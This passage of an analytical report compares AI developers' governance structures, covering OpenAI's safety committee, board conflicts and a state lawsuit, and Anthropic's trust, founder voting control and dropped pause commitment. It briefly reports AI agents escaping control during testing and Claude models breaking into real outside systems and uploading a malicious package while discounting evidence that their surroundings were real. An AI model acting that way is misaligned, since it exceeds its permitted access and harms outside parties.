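They also argued that the Preparedness Framework was out of date. OpenAI had not revised it since April 2025, although it had promised to review it at least once a year. The framework did not specify safeguards for models at the "critical" level of danger, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI had still not written these safeguards in August 2026, when it said that its next model, Astra, might have reached the critical level in its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

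OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and testing, slowed other training and promised to update the framework. It restarted its largest training run on August 28 and released Astra around the beginning of September. Since the committee has the final say on releases, it presumably allowed this one.

OpenAI had no specific safety rule for such a model, so it did not clearly override one. It accepted some delay, which probably cost it money. But it was writing its safeguards while preparing a valuable product for sale, when commercial pressure on them would be strongest. A committee with its own technical staff could have insisted on a finished rule months earlier.

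### Directors with other interests

Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works at the company. In July 2026 two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. Both banks are significant customers of OpenAI.

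The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, lists other connections. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo owned shares. Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion in total.

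Several of OpenAI's directors benefit from the company's growth through their other businesses. These interests do not prove that anyone made a bad decision, and a bank has good reasons to want secure models. But the directors of a body that protects a company's mission should have less to gain from the company's growth than its investors do.

### The second independent director and the missing report

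OpenAI had a year to add a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee, and he can observe meetings of the company's board but can't vote.

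His appointment partly answers the objection that outside guardians know too little to notice a technical fault. He is also unlikely to be complacent. In a post quoted in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce that risk considerably if it did its part.

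The *Report Card* dismissed the appointment as the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. This criticism is right about the full board, where Kolter and Christiano can easily be outvoted. But on a small committee, two members with technical knowledge and no duties to the company could have much more influence.

OpenAI does not appear to have published its first annual report by early December 2026. The restructuring took effect in late October 2025, so the report should have appeared by late October 2026. The memorandum gives no exact date, however, and the company might argue that it has until the end of the year. The delay matters because the report is the obvious place to explain what the committee has done.

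### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation and the company over the July incident. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards. According to Bonta, the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

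OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said that the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and that the company would keep working constructively with the attorney general. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents. OpenAI could still be partly at fault for a shared problem, and no court has yet ruled on Bonta's allegations.

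Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which he could use against any company, so he did not need to rely on OpenAI's nonprofit structure or the mission-only clause. He may have thought these laws would be easier to apply, since he can argue that OpenAI endangered the public and does not have to prove what its directors were thinking.

The lawsuit also raises doubts about the memorandum's arrangements for sharing information. OpenAI had agreed to meet regularly with Bonta's office and to provide timely information about its operations. But Bonta says he had to send subpoenas, and that the company responded mainly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. If so, the meetings did not give his office what it needed to judge whether the nonprofit was doing its job.

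### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, an independent organization that investigated the July incident.

Korbak said that a manager told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He said that OpenAI put nothing in writing and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor how AI agents reason. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) also quotes Wang, who warned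 that anyone who raised concerns "could be next".

OpenAI denied this. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They said there had been a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter, but did not specify what it was. They also said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors.

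Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company that builds dangerous technology needs to control who receives its secrets, and employees who care about safety can still break reasonable rules. OpenAI may also have legal reasons not to discuss its former staff, but it is asking the public to trust an investigation whose findings it has not released.

The three researchers sent their letter to the Safety and Security Committee. Its part-time members depend heavily on researchers like these to report problems, because a chief executive who wanted to hide a problem would not report it. The memorandum guarantees the chair the same information as the company's directors, but it does not protect employees who take a concern to the committee. Whatever OpenAI's real reason for these dismissals, if researchers believe that talking to outsiders could end their careers, the committee may learn about the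 next failed test too late to stop a release.

The committee could investigate them itself, with its own lawyers and access to the evidence, and publish its conclusions without revealing confidential details. That would also show whether the committee is willing to examine the company's managers as well as its models.

### What a stock listing would change

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for an initial public offering (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). It may list its shares in 2027. Nothing in the memorandum ends the nonprofit's rights when OpenAI lists. The Foundation would keep its power to appoint directors as long as it held the Class N shares, and the company would need its approval to weaken that power. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these rights and the committee's contract would survive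 the listing.

A listing would make it slightly easier for shareholders to remove directors. If OpenAI sold 10 new shares for every 100 that exist, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to just under 24%, and the proportion of other shareholders needed to remove a director over the Foundation's objection would fall from about 90% to 87%. It would take several more rounds of fundraising for this to become a serious threat.

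The effect on incentives could be greater. If the committee halted a major release at a listed company, the share price might fall the same day, and thousands of employees would see how much the decision had cost them. A 10% fall would also cut the value of a $200 billion Foundation stake by $20 billion, money the Foundation might have spent on medical research. The Foundation's warrant pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold within 15 years, and the campaigners think this could bias the committee toward speed.

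A stock market listing would strengthen the mission in one respect. The stake a stockholder needs to sue over the balancing duty would fall from roughly $17 billion to $2 million, an amount that safety-minded employees or a charity could afford. The company would also have to tell investors more about its governance and risks.

The Foundation could also give up its control voluntarily, because the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to part with the Class N shares. The directors would have to justify doing so as serving the mission, and an attorney general could challenge the decision in court. But investors who wanted to end the nonprofit's control would need to persuade six of the Foundation's 11 directors rather than win a shareholder vote. Nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board.

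## Anthropic's benefit charter, trust and founder control

Anthropic is a Delaware PBC with no nonprofit parent, and a separate body of trustees chooses part of its board. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and since then a company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders has cast just over half of the ordinary stockholder vote.

Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. A spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust had no power to remove the chief executive or any other employee. This was accurate, but a board can dismiss a chief executive,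 and the trust was due to choose most of the board. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a similar crisis could happen there.

### The trust's design in 2023

Three lawyers who helped draft the original Long-Term Benefit Trust, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, give the fullest public account of it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to serve an aim rather than hold property for particular beneficiaries, as most trusts do. Its aim mirrors the one in Anthropic's charter, to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". But the trustees must also make sure that the company combines this mission with its pursuit of profit, whereas OpenAI's safety committee has a duty only to the mission.

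The trustees hold special Class T shares, which have almost no financial value. In 2023 these shares let them elect one of Anthropic's five directors. The number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. By August 2026 the board had seven seats and the trust could elect a majority of them, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026).

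Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors. They serve one-year terms and must consult the company's directors and chief executive before appointing anyone. One early trustee was Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's safety committee in September 2026. Another, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. His departure left three trustees, including the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, on a body designed for five.

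Trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but receive no shares, so they do not gain when a release raises the share price. They may still have reasons to avoid conflict with the company. A trustee needs colleagues' support every year to keep the position, and Cuéllar's move shows that a trustee can later take a senior management job, though it does not show that he was lenient as a trustee.

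The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need, although the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. They also receive advance notice of certain important board actions. According to thesythesis.ai's commentary in *The Filing*, they can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Unlike OpenAI's committee, they cannot use any of these powers to stop a release.

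If trustees neglect the mission, the company can sue to enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no one else with that right. The trustees may have to oppose the interests of the company and these stockholders, who are therefore more likely to sue when trustees do too much for the mission than when they do too little. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, answers to two attorneys general.

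### The failsafe

The 2023 documents allowed major changes to the trust in three ways. The trustees could agree to a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent.

Morley and colleagues called this last route "a kind of failsafe" that protected stockholders from the trustees. Fried and Reiter describe this investor override as a kill switch. The required supermajority was to grow as Anthropic gained experience with the trust and its technology became more powerful. The lawyers did not give the percentage, so outsiders could not work out which investors would have to agree. Anthropic considered the arrangement "a kind of modest experiment".

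### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on October 26, 2026. The company divides ownership, votes and control of the board among five classes of stock. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes this structure, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, adds some details about Classes E and N.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
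| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, with 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds a single share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The trust, which holds a single share | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the seven founders | Limited matters only | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |

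The founders' share of the vote was a late addition. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of the prospectus and finds no Class F stock in the first. At that stage, the trust's power over the board was the main protection against outside investors. A later draft gave Founder LLC 50.1% of the general vote, however many Class A shares the company issues.

Anthropic had to create this share to keep its founders in control, because years of fundraising had reduced their stakes. Weinberg and Pau put chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at only about 2%. Mark Zuckerberg, by comparison, owns less than 15% of Meta's shares but controls more than half of the votes. Weinberg and Pau also reported that Anthropic wanted the founders' votes to balance the trust's powers. Anthropic describes the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its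 filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

Each founder has one vote within Founder LLC, so any four can direct the entire 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as everyone else's stock. A tie is impossible when all seven members vote yes or no, but one could occur after a founder leaves.

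The founders also own ordinary shares, which give each of them about 1.6% of the total vote after the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Combined with the Class F share, these shares give the seven founders about 61% of the general vote if they act together.

The arrangement lets founders and staff give away wealth while keeping control. Each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their equity, and these donations do not reduce the 50.1%. Anthropic has also promised at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, which will hold non-voting Class N shares. Employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

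### Who fills the seven board seats

The trust elects three directors and can remove them. Stockholders elect another three, but in practice the founders choose them. According to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can take or leave that seat without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

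Anthropic counts the seventh director among those the trust elects, and so says that the trust chooses a majority of the board. The trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors. Gadinis similarly told La Nación that if the trustees disagreed with the directors, they might not be able to remove a majority.

The nominating committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, the chair of its board and Dario Amodei's sister. Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades, normally requires independent directors to do this committee's job, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board. If so, the trust's power allows a founder to sit on the committee and help limit that power.

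### What became of the failsafe

The failsafe appears to remain in place after the listing, but different people can now use it. Fortune (2026) reported in October that the trust's power has no end date but can be amended. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

The founders apparently cannot override the trust alone, although they have about 61% of the general vote. Either the override requires a larger majority or the employees' Class E votes count separately. Either way, outside investors have lost most of their influence over the override, because the remaining 39% of the general vote cannot produce a supermajority if the founders oppose a change to the trust.

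In 2023 the failsafe protected investors from trustees who went too far. Its main users are now the company's managers and staff, whom the trustees are supposed to supervise. Fried and Reiter trusted most investors to use an override responsibly, but a founder would find it harder to be neutral when the trustees were questioning the founder's own decision that a model was safe.

Needing employees' votes could restrain the founders. Staff who have pledged the most to charity have the most Class E votes, and they may care more about the mission than the average employee. But in 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's trustees would need to explain themselves far better than OpenAI's directors did.

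### If the trust and the founders disagreed over a release

Suppose a new Claude model fails an internal safety test. The founders think the fault is minor and want to release the model, while the trustees want a six-month delay. The trustees cannot order a delay themselves, so they have to rely on the directors.

If the three directors elected by the trust proposed a delay and the three chosen by the founders opposed it, the seventh director would decide the vote. If the seventh supported the delay, it would pass by four votes to three. The same four directors could dismiss Dario Amodei if he refused to comply. The founders could not use their 50.1% to replace the trust's three directors, because only the trust can remove them. They would need employees' help to overrule the trust.

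If the seventh director sides with the founders, the release goes ahead. The trustees could replace their own three directors, but they would still have only three votes. They could not remove the seventh director without the consent of a committee that includes Daniela Amodei. The founders also benefit if the seventh seat is empty, because a tied vote does not pass a delay and the managers can go ahead with the release.

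The trust's three directors might not vote together. They have the same balancing duty as other PBC directors and do not take orders from the trustees, so one of them could agree with the founders. The trustees could then replace that director, but perhaps not before the model reached customers. The trustees' right to advance notice covers certain board actions, and managers might release a model without asking the board.

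The founders would therefore probably win a dispute over a single release. The trust is stronger in a longer dispute about who should run the company, because the founders cannot remove its three directors by ordinary vote, and those directors need only one ally. Even then, the founders would win if enough employees backed them. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) describes this part of the structure as murky, and nobody has tested it yet.

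The result is much clearer if outside shareholders want a release and the founders do not, because the outside shareholders cannot win a general vote, elect a director without the founders' support or remove the directors the trust chose. The columnist wrote that they can do "nothing" if management fails them. That slightly overstates the problem, because a PBC's stockholders can sue over the balancing duty. Now that Anthropic is listed, holding $2 million worth of shares is enough to sue, which is about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83.

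### When the founders leave

The founders' 50.1% ends after fewer than three of them remain, rather than on a fixed date, but accounts of the timing differ. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of founders in Founder LLC must stay below three for 90 days, while the Los Angeles Times reports that the 50.1% ends about three years after the number drops below three.

The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to The Standard. Stockholders will vote on only about a third of the seats each year, which makes a hostile takeover slower. Companies have moved away from staggered boards this century because investors prefer to vote on every director each year.

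thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. The employees' Class E shares expire at the same time as the founders' share, so if an override still exists, ordinary stockholders would presumably hold it, as investors did in 2023. Guardians would then face the people most likely to want faster releases, without founders between them.

Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its Class T share. The company's directors would still have to follow its public benefit provisions, though these leave them wide discretion.

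### Pressure that does not depend on votes

Investors without votes can still refuse to provide more money, but this was little threat to Anthropic in 2026. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before selling shares in an offering of about $81 billion.

Anthropic's contracts are a more serious constraint. The Los Angeles Times counts roughly $500 billion in commitments for chips and data centers, including $110 billion to Amazon and $114.5 billion to Google. Anthropic must pay much of the total whether or not it uses the capacity. If it paid the $500 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe $25 billion every six months. A long delay to a major model would leave it paying for computing power that brought in less revenue than planned. Many customers also have no long-term contract and are free to leave, and the five largest customers supplied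 about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Google and Amazon are superstakeholders in Anthropic because they own shares in the company and sell it computing power. Class N stock removes their votes, but they still have influence as suppliers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* calls the company's position a paradox because Anthropic says it must make AI more powerful to make it safer.

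The founders also have money at stake. Each holds about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. A delay that cut the share price by 10% would cost each of them $2 billion on paper, or about $400 million of what they would keep after honoring the pledge to give away 80%. People that wealthy may not care about the loss, but unlike the trustees, they have a financial interest in avoiding it.

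Anthropic bars its trustees, but not the directors they choose, from owning shares. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, holds 9,410 shares. A charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more in the offering, according to Financial Express.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because it could break into computer systems. It gave the model to selected organizations so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software first. The company confidentially filed to go public two months after the decision, and Fortune's *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026) considered the consequences for the listing.

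The danger was at least partly real. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. The practical gain in finding them was less clear. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, so the general public waited about two months for a model of this class.

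Limiting access to Mythos is the strongest evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, since it had a finished product and buyers for it. But there is no public sign that the trust asked for the restriction or that the charter required it. An ordinary company might have done the same for commercial reasons. Anthropic's main customers are businesses, and many of them would have blamed it if criminals had used Mythos against them. Limited access also let Anthropic show large organizations that might later pay for the model what it could do.

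The charter made Anthropic's decision to hold back the model easier to defend in law, and the founders' 50.1% of the vote would protect a similar decision today. If Anthropic held back another model and its share price fell, investors could not vote in directors who would release it.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic and the US Defense Department clashed in early 2026 over the company's limits on how its models are used. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned Anthropic under two government supply-chain laws, according to askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a federal court in California ruled on August 27 that the department's supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation.

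Anthropic risked losing government business by keeping the limits, and it could not have known that it would win in court. But any sales it lost were small compared with its growth, as revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The sanction might have cost the company far more if other customers had left because of it.

This commitment limited how a customer could use a model. Such limits protect people from that customer, but they do not prevent an accident with a model that Anthropic has tested badly. A company could be firm about these limits and still test its models carelessly.

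The managers made and defended this decision publicly, and the trust has no power over individual contracts. The PBC form probably helped by making it harder for a stockholder to complain about lost sales. Anthropic now warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for its mission, according to NDTV Profit. An investor who bought shares after that warning would find it even harder to claim that such a decision surprised them.

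### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out safety measures for increasingly capable models, in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. According to wording quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by the newsletter writer itbb, the policy "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. A longtime critic said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company the way Ulysses was bound to the mast as he sailed past the sirens.

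In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause. Fried and Reiter noted that the remaining promise does not apply if a competitor already has a comparable or better model. A close race will usually have such a competitor.

According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders believed from the start that the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. They reasoned that a developer that paused alone would lose customers, researchers and influence over its rivals, who would build the dangerous model anyway. thezvi finds the same view in the prospectus, where Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

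This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had larger rivals. The cost of keeping the promise had changed much more than the competition had. Anthropic was worth $965 billion by June 2026, so a pause that cut its value by a tenth would have cost investors and staff nearly $100 billion, compared with $400 million when it made the promise. A founder could have written the policy in good faith without foreseeing how tempting it would be to drop it.

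Anthropic lowered its standard after it became expensive to meet, although the change does not prove that the company broke its own rules in training or releasing a particular model.

The charter did not cause the change, and its broad purpose did not prevent it. The promise was in a company policy, so removing it did not require a stockholder vote. If the founders had put it in the charter, as Variant recommends for release tests, removing it would have required one. The trustees do not appear to have objected in public. They may have agreed with the managers, since the trustees' purpose includes the company's commercial success, or they may have raised concerns privately and lost.

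Managers of an ordinary company under the same competitive pressure would probably have made the same choice. That is more damaging to the trust than a decision by managers who were already cautious, because guardians matter most when managers want to loosen a rule.

### METR and the August risk report

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models. In 2026 it gave METR, the independent organization that investigated OpenAI's July incident, access to internal data. METR (2026) concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

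The criticism matters because if AI speeds up AI research, people have less time to test each model before a more capable one replaces it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this acceleration, which applies if the company either observes it or expects it. On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

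Anthropic deserves credit for letting a critic see its data. But it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The concern about technical secrets is sensible, but the redactions leave the public unable to check how wrong the August report was.

METR's review and the coming listing are more likely to have caused the correction than the charter or the trust. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important fact out of its prospectus. Gadinis told La Nación that the transparency expected of public companies could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's corporate structure. The trust could still play an important role if it used its right to request outside reviews before a risk report was published, rather than after an evaluator had found fault with it.

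### Accidents during testing

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

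This could have happened without any investor demanding a faster launch. A profit motive may have affected how carefully Anthropic set up its tests, but judging by the company's account, a nonprofit could have made the same error. Preventing it would have required someone who understood the test environment to check it beforehand.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee for this kind of oversight. When the company filed its prospectus, the members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's experience of regulated drug trials is relevant, but neither member is an AI researcher. OpenAI's committee has two specialists, Zico Kolter and Christiano. thezvi similarly complains that Anthropic's trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

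### The statement calling Anthropic unsafe

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

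Most signers have no inside knowledge of Anthropic, so their number is weak evidence of how the company makes decisions. But their complaint rests on facts that Anthropic has confirmed. They accuse it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cite the February decision on pausing. According to thezvi, the prospectus describes using AI to build better AI as the core of the business plan, and Anthropic says it would lose to its rivals if it failed.

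Anthropic again answers that the world is better off with a careful company in the lead. The founders may well believe this, and their control of the vote lets them act on it without fear of investors. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told La Nación that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She also worried that people in Silicon Valley can become so sure they are helping humanity that they stop asking the right questions. The trustees are best placed to ask those questions, but they need a fourth board vote to act on the answers.

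Investors do not seem to expect the mission to cost them much. The shares came with almost no control and a warning that the company might give up profit, but their price still rose 17% on the first day, according to the Associated Press (2026). Buyers might have paid even more without the trust, since a company growing this fast could attract them anyway.

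## Comparisons with other mission-bound companies and other AI developers

Nobody can observe how OpenAI or Anthropic would have behaved as an ordinary corporation, so the nearest substitute is to compare companies with different legal forms. Most such research covers businesses far smaller than an AI developer, and much of it studies how companies raise money, which is easier to measure than how they treat the public.

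### Investment in benefit corporations

The largest study, Chen and Mezzanotti's *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (2026), examines whether becoming a PBC makes it harder to find investors. It identified more than 6,000 PBCs registered in Delaware by the end of 2024, about 1% of the corporations formed there since 2013, and matched Delaware startups founded between 2013 and 2021 to venture capital deal records. Within three years of founding, 11.2% of the PBCs had raised venture capital, compared with 5.6% of the other startups. The gap stayed large among startups of the same age, industry and home state.

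The timing of conversions suggests that venture investors accept the PBC form willingly, rather than putting up with it because good companies happen to choose it. Among companies that converted to a PBC and also raised venture capital, nearly 80% converted in the same quarter as their first venture investment or later, when investors could usually have blocked the change. The PBCs in venture investors' portfolios were also at least as likely to go public as their other companies.

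Chen and Mezzanotti find that the PBC form attracts investors who already want social benefits. They do not conclude that it makes a company more valuable. Venture firms became 13 percentage points more likely to back a PBC in a given year after raising a fund that mentioned social impact. More than 20 US states have restricted public pension funds from considering anything but financial returns. In states that did so, PBCs' share of venture deals fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of about 1.2%.

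An earlier survey, reported in *Does Benefit Corporation Status Matter to Investors?* (2021), also found that about a third of its 136 investors and 57 business students preferred a benefit corporation even when an ordinary company offered higher returns. Respondents also expected the benefit corporation to behave more responsibly in future, even when both companies had the same responsibility rating.

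These results weaken the claim that a public purpose deters investors, but the sums were small by the standards of AI. The average venture deal for a PBC was $20.3 million. Anthropic's stock offering raised about 4,000 times as much, and investors who would accept lower returns may be too few to supply that much.

There is less evidence on profitability. *Benefit corporation certification and financial performance* (Asma-Arikan, 2024) compared UK companies certified by the nonprofit B Lab with similar uncertified companies. Certified companies that relied heavily on debt became less profitable relative to their peers, while those funded mainly by shareholders did about as well. However, B Lab's certification is a private seal of approval, and a company can have it without being a public benefit corporation.

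### Whether the status changes conduct

Chen and Mezzanotti found one sign that PBCs behave differently from other startups. PBCs were more likely to file patents for environmental technology, though no more likely to file patents in general. That fits companies pursuing an environmental mission, but their founders might have developed the same technology under an ordinary charter. The researchers consider it an open question whether PBCs keep their social promises.

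Listed companies publish more about themselves than private ones do. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) covers 17 of the 19 PBCs that had traded on US markets by the end of 2023. It matches them with 340 ordinary Delaware corporations of similar size that had been listed for the same number of years.

| Average | 17 PBCs | 340 ordinary corporations |
|---|---|---|
| Charter terms that protect directors from lawsuits, out of five | 2.53 | 2.50 |
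| Charter terms that protect the board from shareholder pressure, out of six | 5.06 | 5.00 |
| Liabilities as a share of assets | 12% | 24% |

On the first two measures, the groups were nearly identical. None of the 19 PBCs had made it easier for stockholders to sue over the public benefit, for example by promising to pay their legal costs. Their directors had similar backgrounds to directors of ordinary companies, and their environmental and social ratings were about the same. Those ratings are controversial, so the last finding is weak evidence that the companies behaved alike.

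The PBCs did have less debt and pay lower dividends. Dammann suggests that this could leave their managers more money for social aims, but he calls any explanation conjecture. He did not match companies by industry, so the PBCs may have been in industries where companies borrow less.

Dammann is more optimistic about the form than these figures suggest. Sixteen of the 19 companies had at least one of the following: a heightened vote requirement to protect their PBC status, shares that gave some holders extra votes, or B Lab certification. He takes this as evidence that they were not merely using the form for publicity, and advises lawmakers to let companies experiment before tightening the rules. But five of the 16 had only the certification, which covers a company's past record and cannot bind it in the future. Extra votes for founders protect a mission only as long as the founders believe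 in it, a limit that also applies to Anthropic.

Three of the 19 PBCs had ended their registration as public companies by the end of 2023. The sample is too small to show whether PBCs survive longer than other companies or fail sooner.

### Veeva, Lemonade, Warby Parker and Allbirds

In February 2021, Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to a PBC. Veeva (2021) announced that 99% of voting shareholders had supported the change. They had little reason to object, since day-to-day operations would stay much the same, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Veeva Systems converts to a public benefit corporation* (2021).

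Lemonade, an online insurer, donates part of its revenue to social causes, and Warby Parker gives away a pair of glasses for every pair it sells. Both companies are PBCs, and both programs do some good, but an ordinary corporation could run either one because courts rarely question charitable gifts that might help the business. Warby Parker started its program in 2010, three years before Delaware created the PBC, so the legal form cannot have caused it.

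The shoe company Allbirds is a better test of whether the status lasts, because its business failed and it had to decide what to do next. It became a PBC in its early years to protect its environmental aims and went public in 2021. In 2026 it agreed to sell its shoe business for $39 million, about 1% of the company's peak market value, and announced that it would rent out computing power for AI instead. Wahba (2026) reported in *From wool sneakers to GPUs* that the shares rose 600% that day. The company also asked stockholders to remove its environmental purpose from the charter.

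Allbirds' stockholders approved the amendment in June by 26,898,660 votes to 28,038, according to the company's *Form 8-K* (2026). The company then changed its name to Smartbird and dropped its PBC status, as Stocktwits' *BIRD Stock To Finally Take Flight?* reported. It gave up its environmental purpose just as it was entering the data center business, which uses a great deal of electricity. The vote shows that a purpose clause can do little once nearly every voting stockholder wants to remove it. However, Allbirds was close to collapse, and investors in a thriving company might not do the same.

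### Nursing homes and profit limits

The non-distribution constraint, which stops a nonprofit from paying its surplus to those who control it, should matter most when customers cannot easily judge what they are buying. Researchers often test this in nursing homes, where residents may be too ill to complain and their families see only part of the care.

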